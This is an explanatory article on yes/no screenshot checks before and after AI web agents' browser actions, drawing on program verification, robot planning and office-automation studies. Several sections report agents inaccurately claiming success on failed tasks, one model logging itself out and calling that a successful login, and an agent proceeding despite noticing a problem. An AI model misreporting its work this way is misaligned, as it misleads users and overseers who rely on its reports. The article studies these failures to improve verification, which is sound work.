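# Yes/No Screenshot Checks Before and After the Actions of AI Web Agents

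## What a condition check on a browser action is

A web agent is a program in which a language model operates a browser step by step to carry out a user's task, such as searching for a flight. A condition check tests the page before or after one of those steps. A precondition check tests whether the page is in the state the agent needs before it clicks, types or submits. A postcondition check tests whether the page shows the expected result afterwards. One way to run either check is to give a screenshot to a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text, and ask it a yes/no question. The model or ordinary code that answers the question is called the verifier.

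### The agent loop

Web agents mostly repeat the same cycle of observing the page, choosing an action, carrying it out and observing again. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025) describes a commercial agent that observes pages mainly through text. Its program takes a snapshot of the accessibility tree, the outline of labels and controls that browsers keep for screen readers, and numbers every control. The language model then outputs an instruction such as "type this into element 39". The program finds that element, types the text and sends the model a new snapshot. Other agents use screenshots, or both text and screenshots.

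If the program cannot carry out the action, the model gets an error message, for example that the element is no longer on the page. If it can, the browser reports success, which means only that the input was delivered. In Selenium, a long-established tool for controlling browsers from code, a click means finding the centre of the element and sending it a series of mouse events, according to The Automated Tester's *How Selenium Works*. What happens next depends on the page's own code.

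A browser action sometimes does nothing because the page isn't ready. Many sites first send a static version of a page and then the scripts that make it interactive, a process web developers call hydration. Before those scripts run, a button can look ready and be enabled even though no code is in place to handle a click. Playwright's *Navigations*, part of the manual for Microsoft's browser-automation library, warns that a click at this stage has no effect, and that text typed into a field may vanish when the remaining scripts load. Neither case produces an error, so the result is a silent failure if the agent carries on or reports success.

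The second observation in the loop gives the model a chance to notice that an action failed, but it is not a condition check. In Vardanyan's agent, the model includes a short evaluation of its previous step in each new command, along with a note for its own memory. The program discards the old snapshot and keeps the note. If the model wrongly writes "form submitted", the mistake stays in the record after the evidence against it is gone. A condition check replaces the free-form remark with a yes/no question about a specific thing on the page.

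Looking at the page before and after every action takes time, which is a reason to do it less often. Vardanyan's agent sent actions in batches, so it filled in a 28-field form with 10 commands instead of 38 and finished 57% faster, but it did not look at the page between fields in the same batch.

### Where the two terms come from

"Precondition" and "postcondition" are terms from program verification, the part of computer science concerned with proving programs correct. In 1969 Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, introduced the notation P {Q} R, now known as a Hoare triple. It means that if P is true before program Q starts, R will be true when Q finishes. (If Q never finishes, the triple promises nothing.) Hoare credited the approach mostly to Robert Floyd. Triples chain together by a rule of composition:

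If P {Q₁} R₁ and R₁ {Q₂} R, then P {Q₁; Q₂} R.

When the first step produces exactly the condition the second requires, the two steps together lead from P to R. Hoare wanted programmers to prove such statements from the program text rather than test the program on some examples and trust that it would always work.

*Applying "Design by Contract"* (Meyer, 1992) made the conditions part of everyday programming. In Eiffel, Meyer's programming language, a routine states what it requires from its caller (the precondition) and what it ensures in return (the postcondition). Eiffel's *Building bug-free O-O software* gives the example of a contract between an airline and a passenger. The passenger must be at Santa Barbara airport five minutes before departure, with acceptable baggage and a paid ticket, and the airline must then bring the passenger to Chicago. A broken precondition is a bug in the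 caller, and a broken postcondition is a bug in the routine. Programmers can also have the program test these conditions as it runs and raise an exception when one fails.

Web agents have adopted the vocabulary of preconditions and postconditions but little of the logic behind it. An agent mostly cannot read a website's code, so it cannot prove anything about the site and must test every condition at run time. The rule that a failed postcondition is the fault of the called code doesn't hold either. If the agent presses the wrong button and the site does what that button is for, the postcondition fails, but the agent is at fault as the caller. Meyer also insisted that a violated condition always means a bug, and that programs should handle expected cases with ordinary if-statements. An agent's designers expect some checks to fail and plan a response, so these checks are if-statements by Meyer's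 standard.

Meyer would probably have called many of these checks redundant as well. If the last step's postcondition already guarantees the next step's precondition, a second test only adds clutter. But Meyer saw that this argument fails when several processors share a queue, because another processor can fill it between the test for free space and the insertion. Web pages can change between steps in much the same way, as prices refresh and banners slide in. An action may then be stale, meaning that it was chosen from a screenshot that no longer matches the page. A precondition check just before a click can therefore be worth having even when the previous check passed.

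### Two adults on a flight form

*ReUseIt* (Liu, Sra and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that puts yes/no screenshot checks before and after an agent's browser actions. One mistake that motivated the system happened on Booking.com, where an agent trying to add adults pressed the "+" beside children.

Suppose the form starts at one adult and no children, and the user wants two adults. With checks, the step could go like this:

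1. **Precondition.** The verifier gets a screenshot and the question "Is the passenger menu open, with a plus button in the Adults row?" On yes, the agent goes ahead. On no, it opens the menu or closes whatever is covering it, and the verifier looks again.
2. **Action.** The agent clicks the plus button in the Adults row once.
3. **Postcondition.** The verifier gets a new screenshot and the question "Does the passenger field show 2 adults?" On yes, the agent moves on to the dates. On no, it tries a fallback action, an alternative way of doing the same step, and the verifier answers again.

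In Liu and colleagues' system, OpenAI's GPT-4o chooses the actions, answers the yes/no questions and explains each answer. The agent can retry up to three times. If the step still fails, the user receives an explanation of where and why it failed.

This sequence would catch the Booking.com mistake, because the field reads one adult and one child and the verifier would answer no. With a looser question, such as "Does the form show 2 travellers?", the verifier would answer yes despite the error.

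The original question, "Does the passenger field show 2 adults?", is also incomplete. On the retry, the agent finds the right button, but the form now shows two adults and one child. The verifier correctly answers yes, and the site returns fares for three people. The condition should have been two adults and no children. Even a perfectly accurate verifier can't make up for a condition that omits part of what the user asked for.

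### Checks by code and checks by looking

Finding out whether a button is greyed out rarely takes a vision-language model. The browser holds a structured record of the elements on a page, the DOM, which code can read without looking at pixels. As Playwright's *Auto-waiting* sets out, the library tests five things before it clicks:

- The programmer's description of the target matches exactly one element.
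- The element is visible, meaning that it has a size above zero and no style setting that hides it.
- It is stable: its position and size have stayed the same for two consecutive animation frames.
- It is enabled.
- It would receive the click, with no other element lying on top at that point.

Playwright waits until all five conditions hold, and the action fails with an error if time runs out first. It runs fewer checks for other actions. Before filling a text field, it skips the checks for movement and overlap but requires the field to be editable. It runs no checks before a bare key press.

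All five are preconditions, and they are the same for every button on every site. The two plus buttons on the flight form both pass, and so does a button on a page that has not finished hydrating. Playwright's remedy for the hydration problem is for the site's developers to keep controls disabled until hydration finishes, which doesn't help an agent visiting someone else's site. A completely transparent element also counts as visible. "Disabled" refers to a property of four standard kinds of form element, so a greyed-out button that does nothing counts as enabled if it was built from another kind of element.

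Code can also test postconditions. Playwright has assertions that retry until a stated condition holds, and reading the number from the adults counter might take one line of code and gives an exact answer. But someone has to know which element holds the number, and that element will be different on the next travel site. The best argument for asking a question about the screenshot instead is that the same question can be reused there unchanged.

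Code that reads the page also misses some things that a screenshot shows. Vardanyan points out that Google Sheets, Figma and Canva draw most of their interface on a canvas, a single picture area whose contents do not appear in the DOM as separate controls. A text snapshot also may not show which of several stacked dialogs is on top.

A screenshot normally leaves out everything below the edge of the window, including fields and error messages that the accessibility tree would list. Vision models also have trouble with fine detail. Vardanyan found that they could not reliably place a box around a single day, 24 pixels wide, in a date picker. Pointing at a cell is harder than answering a question about it, but "Is 14 November selected?" depends on the same few pixels. Checking a screenshot is also slower than checking with code. Abrich (2026), in *Screenshots Are Not State*, reports a median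 of 119 milliseconds for a small vision model running locally, against less than 5 for the code checks that the same system makes before saving.

Some facts are in neither the pixels nor the DOM. Abrich's examples are an unopened tab, a closed mail folder and a saved record that no list displays. If the screen looks the same whether or not the record exists, even a better model can't tell from that screen whether it does. Finding out requires a read-back, which means reopening or querying the saved record instead of trusting the screen shown after saving.

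### When the verifier is wrong

Setting the verifier's answer against the truth gives four cases.

| | The condition holds | The condition does not hold |
|---|---|---|
| **Verifier answers yes** | Correct pass: the agent goes on | False acceptance: the agent goes on with the error in place |
| **Verifier answers no** | False alarm: the agent redoes or abandons a step that had worked | Correct catch: the agent tries a fallback action or stops |

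False acceptance is usually the more harmful error. Abrich argues that in hospital and insurance back offices, stopping to ask a person for approval takes seconds, while a silent error can leave a missing, wrong, duplicate or unauthorised record. The stakes are lower on the flight form, where a wrong passenger count produces a useless list of fares and nobody loses money until someone pays.

False alarms are not always harmless, though. If the counter already reads 2 and the verifier misreads it, another click makes it 3. Repeating a payment is worse. A false alarm can also occur when the verifier reads the screenshot correctly, because a screenshot taken just before the counter redraws still shows 1 even though the click worked.

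Neither error rate is meaningful alone, since a verifier that always answers no never falsely accepts an action. Abrich makes the same point about whole systems, which can reduce silent errors to zero by declining to confirm that any task succeeded.

The usual statistical names for these errors can be confusing because sources differ on which result is "positive". A false alarm is a false positive for Abrich, who counts an objection as positive, but a false negative for Liu and colleagues, who count success as positive.

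The table also doesn't show whether the condition itself is wrong, because it only compares the verifier's answer with that condition. In the flight form example, the search for two adults and an unwanted child counts as a correct pass.

### One action and the whole task

Checking whether one click worked requires different evidence from checking whether the agent did what the user asked. Liu and colleagues use GPT-4o for both. Their condition checks examine the page before and after a single action, while there is still time to respond to a problem. Their whole-task judge scores the run for a benchmark after it has ended, using the task description, the last three screenshots and the agent's final answer.

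A human rater reviewed 45 of the judge's verdicts and agreed with 35. The published precision and recall, 0.852 and 0.793, imply that the judge passed 4 of the 16 runs that had failed and rejected 6 that had succeeded. The sample is small, and the comparison evaluates the judge, not the checks on single actions.

A run can pass every action check and still fail as a task. Under Hoare's rule of composition, ruling this out would require each step to establish everything the next one needs, and the last step to establish the user's goal. Agents' checks have gaps, so if none covers the date, a search with the right passengers on the wrong day passes them all. A run can also fail a check but complete the task, as when an agent fails to work the passenger menu but gets two adults into the search another way and returns the right fares. A judge given only the last three screenshots may never be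 shown the passenger menu.

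## How browser agents fail without noticing

An agent usually ends a run by declaring the task finished, which is weak evidence that it did the task. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested agents on seven self-hosted websites, so they could judge each run by the site's stored data instead of the agent's report. They ran each of 519 tasks twice, once on the normal site and once with a fault that a competent person could detect and work around, such as a slow network, a misaligned label or a save that never reached the server. A run passed only if the stored data contained every required change and no protected data had changed.

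With the faults in place, the pass rates of six agents that read pages as text fell by an average of 22.9 percentage points. In 75% of their failures, the agent declared the run finished although a required change was missing. Depending on the agent, 54% to 85% of the runs it declared finished had failed. When people tried 140 of the tasks, their first-attempt pass rate fell by only 10 points.

Forged successes, where the server's reply indicated success but the record did not change, were especially damaging, and 70% of these runs failed. Only reading the record back would reveal this fault, because a screenshot verifier would likely answer yes when the page shows a "Saved" message.

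The researchers planted these faults, so the rates don't measure how often ordinary websites cause them. But agents also rarely report failure on unmodified software. In *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026), an agent attempted 361 desktop tasks and failed 71. It claimed success at the end of 64 of the failed tasks and declared failure in none, although it had a command for doing so. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), false claims of success made up 75.8% of failures among coding agents that explicitly signal completion. Language models that judged the runs tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence of success, which is a good reason to give a verifier the page rather than the agent's account of it.

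### The agent that logged itself out

An experimenter working alone got a similar result from 160 runs of a browser agent, 20 for each combination of four tasks and two models. After each run, a program checked the page against a success condition the agent had never seen. In 91 runs, the agent reported success on a task it had not done. It never reported failure, but in five other runs it reached the step limit without reporting a result.

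The results varied a lot by task. Both models passed a login task every time and almost always failed a counting task. On a deletion task, Mistral Small failed silently 12 times out of 20 and gpt-oss-120b only twice, although gpt-oss-120b had done slightly worse at counting. With so few tasks, this is weak evidence about which model is more reliable overall, or whether either is.

In 34 of 89 runs of the login task, a third model, Llama-3.3-70B, logged itself out and then reported that the login had succeeded. It first entered the username and password, pressed the login button and correctly noted that a Logout link had appeared, which meant that it was logged in. Then it clicked that link. The page went back to showing a Login link, which the agent reported as proof that the login had succeeded. The rate of this failure ranged from 10% to 60% between sessions with the same code and prompt.

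The experimenter first thought this was a general property of browser agents and built two new tasks to reproduce it. Neither produced a silent failure in ten runs, so the experimenter retracted the claim. Agents also sometimes report failures. When the experimenter cleared the cookies halfway through the login task, the login page came back, which is hard to miss, and Mistral Small reported the problem in 18 of 20 runs.

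A postcondition check might have caught the Llama failure, but only if someone had set the question in advance. The answer to "Does the page show a Logout link?" is yes after the third action and no after the fourth. The agent's final remark was wrong because the agent changed the test to suit the page. The experimenter had planned to add checks after each action and compare the results, but never made the comparison because the company hosting the Llama model withdrew it and the other two models didn't make the mistake.

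### Four places where a step can break

In the Llama runs the model chose the wrong action, but often the model chooses correctly and the fault is in the harness, the code between the model and the browser. *WebFovea* (Han, 2026) describes a screenshot-based agent built for a competition on live websites, and divides each of the agent's steps into parsing, execution, feedback and observation. All four stages can fail without producing an error.

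Parsing turns the model's reply into an action. Han's model sometimes added a stray formatting marker to the end of its reply, and the harness typed the marker into the website's search box along with the search term. The site searched for that exact text and found nothing. This happened in 15 of 305 runs. Han could score 13 of those 15, and 12 failed.

Execution carries out the action on the page. The service running the model shrank every screenshot from 1,920 pixels wide to about 1,440, but the harness treated the model's coordinates as full-size ones. Every click therefore landed at three quarters of its intended distance from the top left corner. The model had been accurate to within a few pixels all along. The prompt also promised that a line break at the end of typed text would press Enter, and the harness never pressed it. Of 356 typing commands, 79 relied on that promise. (Even a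 well-aimed click can be stale.)

Some dropdown menus open in a layer that the browser draws outside the page, so they never appear in the agent's screenshots. In one task, the model clicked the same dropdown nine times and gave up. A screenshot check would not help here, because the verifier would classify the menu as closed even when it was open.

To give the model feedback on its actions, Han's harness records a "fingerprint" of the DOM before and after each one, including the page's address, number of elements and text length. If the two fingerprints match, the model receives a one-sentence note. *Avenir-Web* (2026) describes a similar comparison, which marks a click or typing action as failed if the page stays the same. Both agents also read typed text back from the field.

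The fingerprint can also be wrong. At first it covered only the main page, not the separate pages that websites embed in it, such as interactive charts. After a successful click inside an embedded chart, the harness reported no detectable change, and the model abandoned the action. Han also had to stop counting a shift of keyboard focus into the embedded page as a change, because otherwise every click there would have looked successful.

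The model can see some chart values only while the pointer hovers over them, and a target may be far down a long page. Han added actions for hovering and for scrolling to a given piece of text.

Han entered the competition four times with the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, and the score rose from 31 to 57 out of 100. Each entry combined several changes and ran once, so the scores don't show how much each repair helped. About 7 of the first 10 points gained came from finishing more tasks before time ran out. The evidence for the coordinate repair is better. The version that introduced it solved 20 of 24 development tasks, up from 8, though it included other changes too.

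### How common the defects are

The failures Han describes come from one agent. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) looked for defects of this kind in 40 open-source programs, of which 16 operate browsers, 17 desktops and 7 phones. The programs were selected from about 500 GitHub repositories because they had a working agent loop, real tools for observing and acting, and enough code and bug reports to study.

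These programs had about 2,000 bug reports. Keyword filters, a language model and manual review cut them to 208 candidates, and the researchers confirmed 99 failures, either by reproducing them or by studying developers' fixes. They then searched the other 39 programs for each of the 99 failures and counted only the matches they reproduced. This brought the total to 335 failures, which they sorted into 11 patterns.

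| Defect pattern | What goes wrong | Browser agents affected (of 16) | All agents affected (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress check failure | The agent keeps repeating steps without checking whether they change anything | 11 | 26 |
| Lifecycle propagation failure | The program keeps using a window or session that has closed, or misreads a stop signal | 8 | 23 |
| Tool schema mismatch | The program cannot parse the model's command or match it to a tool | 7 | 25 |
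| Context budget overflow | A tool returns more text or images than the model can take in | 6 | 19 |
| Parameter semantics error | The program alters a valid command, for example scrolling 500 pixels instead of 200 | 6 | 10 |
| Target grounding error | The program links the intended target to the wrong element or position | 5 | 15 |
| Observation hallucination | The program accepts a target or a result that does not exist | 4 | 13 |
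| Missing execution preconditions | The program acts before the target is ready | 4 | 13 |
| State exposure gap | The model's view omits something that affects the next action | 3 | 7 |
| Temporal feedback mismatch | The program reports success before the screen has settled | 3 | 8 |
| Escalation boundary failure | The agent treats a security barrier, such as a CAPTCHA, as an ordinary page | 2 | 2 |

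Nine in ten of the programs had at least two of these patterns. Of the 335 failures, 119 produced wrong behaviour without a crash or any other signal to stop. In one, a desktop agent typed a WhatsApp message and tried to click the send button, but its own transparent status window covered the button and received the click, so the message was never sent.

The 119 cases are a subset of confirmed failures, so they don't measure how often runs fail silently. The search across programs started from known mistakes, so it could not find new kinds. Most of the programs were less than a year old, and commercial agents may have better safeguards.

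Screenshot checks would help with only some of these defects. They can't repair a parser that crashes over a missing comma, but they are a natural remedy for missing preconditions and for progress check failures, the most common pattern among the browser agents. *BrowserForge* (2026) reports that the main failure in 29% of its agent's runs was a progress check failure, in which the agent clicked the same spot four or more times while the page stayed the same.

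### "Completed" without a second look

One helper function in the browser agent Skyvern lacks a postcondition check. It performs an action on the page and returns a result marked "completed" without looking at the page again. Like a browser's own success report, this label doesn't mean that the action worked.

Shao and colleagues found this with MALVAGUARD, a detector that reads an agent's source code without running it. It looks for places where the program observes or acts on an interface, or calls the model, then searches the surrounding code for a suitable check and reports a defect if it finds none. For the Skyvern helper, it suggested checking the visible state of the page after the action.

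MALVAGUARD also raised a false alarm in Skyvern, which sometimes presses Escape to clear a possible overlay, waits 0.3 seconds and tries again. MALVAGUARD detected a fixed pause with no check after it and reported the same kind of defect. But the pause is part of a recovery routine that hands control back to the language model if the retry fails, and that safeguard was outside the code MALVAGUARD examined.

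The detector, MALVAGUARD, was also tested on 20 further programs in which 112 defects had been confirmed by hand. It reported 150 defects, of which 86 were real, giving a precision of 57.3% and a recall of 76.8%. This is good enough to give a developer a list of places to inspect, but not to establish whether a program is safe. Recall was lower for progress check failures and missing preconditions, because the relevant checks often span several components. These are two of the patterns where condition checks would be most useful.

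### Seeing the problem and carrying on

Some failures are worse than "without noticing" suggests. *Anchor* (Rana and Ivanov, 2026) tested agents in Odoo, a program that businesses use to manage sales, purchases and stock. In one run, a browser agent using GPT-5.5 had to enter a sales order for 17 units for a customer called Flint Arena. The agent read the page through its accessibility tree, without screenshots.

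After clicking the product, the agent wrote that a blank line had appeared. It suspected the selection had failed and suggested that "maybe the dropdown closed on its own", but it went on without confirming that the customer, product, quantity, price and date had been saved. The final database failed the tests for confirmed sales orders and for covering customers' demand, among others.

Rana and Ivanov write that the agent should have stopped, reopened the order and looked for a confirmed line with 17 units, the list price and the right due date. This would have been a read-back. A yes/no question about the form might have caught the blank line earlier, but the agent had already described the problem in its own words, so the check would have helped only if a "no" had prevented the agent from moving on.

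Later in the same run, the agent wrote that a supplier called Conduit would deliver too late, and then created the purchase from Conduit anyway. To catch this mistake, a check would have to compare the delivery date with the customer's deadline. Asking whether the form shows the chosen supplier would not catch it.

Problems with creating, confirming or filling in sales orders appeared in 66% of the browser agents' failed runs, compared with 13% of failed runs by coding agents that used Odoo's programming interface. Rana and Ivanov attribute many browser failures to uncertainty about the state of the page. That uncertainty may not explain the whole gap, because the agents had different tools as well as different views of Odoo.

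Han tested whether telling the model that an action had failed is enough to stop it repeating the action. On ten tasks where the agent had been stuck in loops, the harness added notes that nothing had changed. The agent still solved none of the tasks and used the same 400 steps in total. It acknowledged the notes in its written reasoning, then repeated the action. Ten tasks with one model can't establish a general rule, but they suggest that an accurate "no" may not change an agent's behaviour.

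Han then tried ending a run after six steps without a change. This turned no failures into successes and stopped one task that would otherwise have succeeded, so Han removed the rule. The final agent instead has per-task limits on particular actions, such as ten text searches and two page reloads. Once the agent reaches a limit, the harness blocks the action and returns the reason.

### Letting the acting model judge

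Han's agent has no separate verifier. The harness returns facts, such as the text now in a field, and the model that chose the action decides whether it worked. The openJiuwen team at Huawei defends the same arrangement in *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026), arguing that the harness should make every outcome checkable and the acting model should check it without extra model calls.

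The team's agent operates desktop programs. When the model calls for a click or typing in a particular window, the harness first tries to bring that window to the front. If it can't, it sends no input and reports a failure. Otherwise it performs the action, waits 0.8 seconds and returns a success mark with a new screenshot of the window. The mark means only that the input was delivered, and the model judges the effect from the screenshot. The agent can also read back a saved file from disk.

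The advantages of this are that the acting model already has the purpose of the action in its context, and there is no second model to pay for or wait for. Using Claude Opus 5, the agent scored 93.5% on OSWorld-Verified, a set of 361 desktop tasks, while Anthropic's own agent scored 83.4% with the same model. But the two agents also differ in how they prepare for tasks and manage memory, so the 10-point difference can't be attributed to the checks alone.

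A narrower test removed the success marks, the automatic screenshots and the requirement that the target window come to the front. The full agent scored 49 out of 49, and the reduced version, which could not have scored higher, scored 47. Each version ran once, and the team traced neither loss to a missing check.

The clearer effect was on cost. On 26 image-editing tasks, the agent without automatic screenshots requested one 195 times instead of 61, and its estimated cost rose by 57%. It still checked its work, but each check required a separate model call. The test therefore supports showing the result of every action automatically. We can't conclude from it whether a separate verifier would catch more errors, because neither version had one.

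One of the two lost tasks does show a weakness in self-checking. The user wanted uppercase text converted to lowercase. The agent converted only the passages written entirely in capitals, then opened the saved file and confirmed the change. The benchmark required every letter to be lowercase. The agent read the file back correctly but compared it with its own interpretation of the request. A separate verifier might have interpreted the request differently or made the same mistake.

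A DOM fingerprint also can't show the acting model whether the right thing changed. On the flight form, the fingerprint would change after a click on either plus button.

The acting model also can't reliably decide when it needs to look more closely. Han observes that the model is often confident when it is wrong, and therefore wrote some checks into the prompt as fixed rules. Under one rule, the model had to compare a value read from the screenshot with the page's text before answering. It did so in five of six test tasks, but this corrected none of them, partly because the model searched for labels that matched many elements.

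As future work, Han plans an independent verifier that would see only the task, the final screenshot and the proposed answer, and would look for mistakes such as reading a value from the wrong row of a table. It is doubtful that one screenshot would be enough. Kumar and colleagues found that a language model judging runs from a single screenshot was ineffective at telling their agent's failures from its successes.

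## Early yes/no checks in robot planning and office automation

By 2023, some robot planners had a separate verifier that answered narrow questions about an image. A classical planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from a starting state to a goal. It works from a list of statements about the world, such as "the plate is in the robot's hand", rather than from direct observation. For each action, a programmer writes down which statements must be true beforehand (its preconditions) and which ones the action changes (its effects). If those definitions are right, the plan is right too, as long as every action works. But robots sometimes drop things, and the plan would then continue to the washing step even though the plate is on the floor.

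### Questions from a planner's own definitions

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Classical Task Planners via Vision-Language Models*, used these definitions to produce the checks. Their system, TPVQA, turns each precondition and effect into a question with a hand-written template. It then puts the question to a vision-language model, along with the view from the robot's camera. The action place_on(A, B), which puts object A on top of object B, has two preconditions:

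- in_hand(A), which becomes "Is object A in a robot's hand?"
- near(B), which becomes "Is there an object B in the image?"

Once in_hand has a template, every action that requires something in the hand has a check, and nobody has to write new questions for a new task. Websites don't have such definitions, so a web agent's checks must come from another source.

The template for near(B) is too loose. A table on the far side of the room can be in the image without the robot being near it, so the robot can get a correct yes and start an action whose precondition doesn't hold.

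If a precondition fails, TPVQA corrects the planner's list of statements, and the planner makes a new plan. In one example, the robot is about to wash a plate, the model detects no plate in the robot's hand, and the new plan sends the robot back to the table. If an effect fails, the robot repeats the action until the effect checks pass. TPVQA rechecks the preconditions before each attempt because, for example, an apple that missed the table may now be on the floor.

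The model's answers could contradict each other. For example, it might answer yes both when asked if the apple was on the table and when asked if it was in the robot's hand. To handle this, the researchers used a majority rule, under which the robot re-plans or repeats an action only if most of the answers are unfavourable. Taken literally, the rule lets place_on go ahead with one of its two preconditions unmet. It prevents some false alarms but causes more false acceptances.

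The team tested TPVQA on three simulated household chores in which each action had a 25% chance of failing. For each action, the simulator had ten pictures of success and ten of failure. A fifth of the pictures were real photographs, and the rest came from the image generator DALL-E, mostly as variations on real ones. The verifier was ViLBERT, an early vision-language model with no special training for robots. Its accuracy depended heavily on the question:

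| Question | Clean dishes | Serve breakfast | Eat apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| About each precondition | 63% | 53% | 70% |
| "Is the action possible?" | 58% | 33% | 43% |
| About each effect | 79% | 60% | 71% |
| "Was the action successful?" | 45% | 30% | 47% |

"Is the plate clean?" was easier for the model than "Was wash plate successful?", presumably because it is about something visible in the picture. A planner with no camera, and therefore no verifier, completed more tasks than two systems that used only general questions like the second.

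### Before the action, after it, or both

A year later, the same group replaced ViLBERT with GPT-4 in *DKPROMPT* (Zhang, Altaweel and colleagues, 2024). They tested the new system on five household tasks in a more realistic simulator, with initial plans of 4 to 12 actions.

DKPROMPT also stopped asking GPT-4 about conditions that a camera can't show, and asked only about visible ones, such as whether a cabinet was open. The simulator supplied a few facts that a robot could sense in other ways, such as whether its hand was empty. For conditions that the robot couldn't perceive, such as whether a cup was full or an appliance was on, DKPROMPT proceeded as if everything had gone well, much like a web agent that accepts a "Saved" message without checking.

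GPT-4 could also answer "skip" when it was unsure. A skip left the planner's beliefs unchanged, and since the planner normally assumes by default that its actions work, a skip had the same effect as a yes. This is tolerable when the worst outcome is a cup left in a cabinet, but for a payment it would be safer to treat a skip as a no.

The researchers then removed one kind of check at a time and compared the success rates:

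| Task | Both checks | Effects only | Preconditions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boil water in the microwave | 66.7% | 50.0% | 17.6% |
| Bring in empty bottles | 90.0% | 93.8% | 75.0% |
| Cook a frozen pie | 60.9% | 26.7% | 35.0% |
| Halve an egg | 75.0% | 66.7% | 55.0% |
| Store firewood | 40.0% | 28.0% | 20.0% |
| Average | 66.5% | 53.0% | 41.5% |

(The five figures for preconditions only actually average 40.5%, so the published 41.5% may be a slip.)

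If an agent can make only one check per action, these results favour checking after the action. Precondition checks didn't help at all on the bottle task, though they did better than the checks afterwards on the pie task.

Precondition checks add 13.5 points on average even though the robot has already confirmed the effects of its last action, probably because an effect check covers only what that action was supposed to change. In the simulator, a robot can drop an object while travelling to the next one, and a check on whether it has found the next one won't reveal the loss. In a demonstration on a real robot, a container slipped from the gripper between two steps. GPT-4 answered no to "Is the container in a robot's hand?", and the planner sent the robot to find another container. A web agent would face the same problem if a page cleared a field that the agent had filled three steps earlier.

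In this simulator, only the robot's own actions caused surprises. Websites also change on their own, which might make precondition checks more valuable there, but the experiment could not test this.

A precondition check can also show that the work is already done. *WorldGUI* (2025) describes an agent for desktop programs that checks before each subtask whether it is still needed, and evaluates each action after taking it. The first check matters when a task starts from an unusual state. For example, if somebody has already ticked the right box in a settings window, an agent that clicked it anyway would untick it.

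### When too many answers have to be right

The results from the household simulator looked promising, but they came from five tasks that nobody outside the group could rerun. DKPROMPT could also re-plan after a failure, while the model it was compared with, which planned directly from images, could not. *ViPlan* (Merler, Dainese and colleagues, 2025) introduced a public benchmark that gives both methods the same chance to recover.

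In one method, the vision-language model chooses the actions based on what it sees in the scene. In the other, a classical planner chooses the actions and the model only answers yes/no questions. The model first answers a question about each visible condition in the initial scene, then checks the preconditions and effects of each action. If an answer conflicts with the planner's predicted state, the model checks the whole scene again and the planner makes a new plan.

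The yes/no method solved 46% of the tasks with coloured blocks on a table, and the direct method solved 9%. In simulated homes, the direct method did better, solving 34% of the tasks against 5% for the yes/no method. These are averages over five open-weight models and four variants of each method. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 also did better with the yes/no method on the block tasks and with the direct method in the simulated homes.

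Merler and colleagues attribute the poor household results to small errors that accumulate. The stronger models were almost perfect at telling whether one block was on another. In the household tasks, even the best models were less than 90% accurate at telling whether something was open, within reach or next to something else. A single run could require up to 120 answers. If each answer were right 99% of the time and the errors were independent, all 120 would be right in only 30% of runs. At 95% accuracy, all 120 would be right in about one run in 500.

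Wrong answers did different kinds of damage. In one run, the model denied that an orange block was on top of its column. The planner ruled out the move it needed, found no other plan and gave up. In another, the robot had to open two windows, one of which was already open. The model looked at the open window and said it was closed, so the planner tried to open it, which the simulator refused. Errors like this can trap the robot in a loop. (The question was "Is the window open?" and the wrong answer was no, but this was still a false acceptance, because the action required a closed window.)

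Asking the model to reason step by step before answering made no consistent difference, and neither did reminding it of the action that had just failed.

The 5% figure does not predict how web agents will perform. A classical planner treats every answer as true, so one mistake can ruin all its later plans, while a language model can look at the page again after an implausible no. A web agent's check may also involve only one or two questions. But the arithmetic still applies to an agent that checks every click, so it is better to ask fewer questions and to ask about things that are easy to see.

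### GPT-4 and thirty office workflows

Companies have for years automated repetitive office work with bots that follow fixed scripts, but they have had to pay people to watch the bots. *Automating the Enterprise with Foundation Models* (Wornow, Narayan and colleagues, 2024) describes one company whose invoice bot started at 60% accuracy and took six months to reach 95%. Two employees still monitored it. The paper also presents ECLAIR, a system that used GPT-4 to learn a workflow, carry it out and check the result.

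To test the checking, they took 30 workflows from WebArena, a set of practice websites for web agents. The tasks involved GitLab, which programmers use to manage code, and Magento, which is software for running online shops. People recorded themselves completing each workflow, and the researchers turned the recordings into four tests by altering some of the screenshots to make artificial failures:

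| What GPT-4 had to judge | How the researchers made failures | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the action take effect? | They used one screenshot as both "before" and "after" | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Is the action possible now? | They showed a random screenshot from earlier in the workflow | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| Is the workflow complete? | They cut the recording short | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Did the recording follow the written procedure? | They shuffled or deleted screenshots | 0.88 | 0.83 |

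Precision is the share of GPT-4's yes answers that were right, and recall is the share of true successes to which it said yes.

For the test of whether an action took effect, we can turn these figures into error rates, because the researchers used three failures for every success. Take 100 successes and 300 failures. A recall of 0.85 means that GPT-4 accepted 85 of the successes. A precision of 0.95 means that those 85 were 95% of everything it accepted, so it accepted about 89.5 cases, of which 4.5 were failures. In symbols, with precision P, recall R and k failures per success:

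False acceptance rate = R(1 − P) / (kP) = (0.85 × 0.05) / (3 × 0.95) ≈ 1.5%

False alarm rate = 1 − R = 15%

Both rates are approximate, because Wornow and colleagues averaged precision and recall over the workflows instead of pooling all the answers.

The 1.5% false acceptance rate comes from an easy test. Every failed action was shown as a pair of identical screenshots, so a few lines of code that compare two images would have caught them all. On a live page, even a click that does nothing rarely leaves the screenshot exactly the same, because adverts rotate and buttons change colour under the pointer. The test also included no actions that did the wrong thing, such as pressing the plus button beside "children" by mistake. That press changes the screen, so the 1.5% rate doesn't measure whether GPT-4 would have noticed the mistake.

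The false alarm rate is more informative because the successes were real. The written procedures for these workflows averaged 8.7 steps, so if each step were one action, a flawless run would set off about 1.3 false alarms.

GPT-4 did much worse at judging whether an action was possible. It recognised only 36% of the moments when the action could go ahead, a false alarm rate of 64%, so an agent that relied on it would have refused to act most of the time. The false acceptance rate depends on the number of failures in the test, which the paper doesn't give. It would be about 18% with equal numbers of successes and failures, and 6% with three failures per success.

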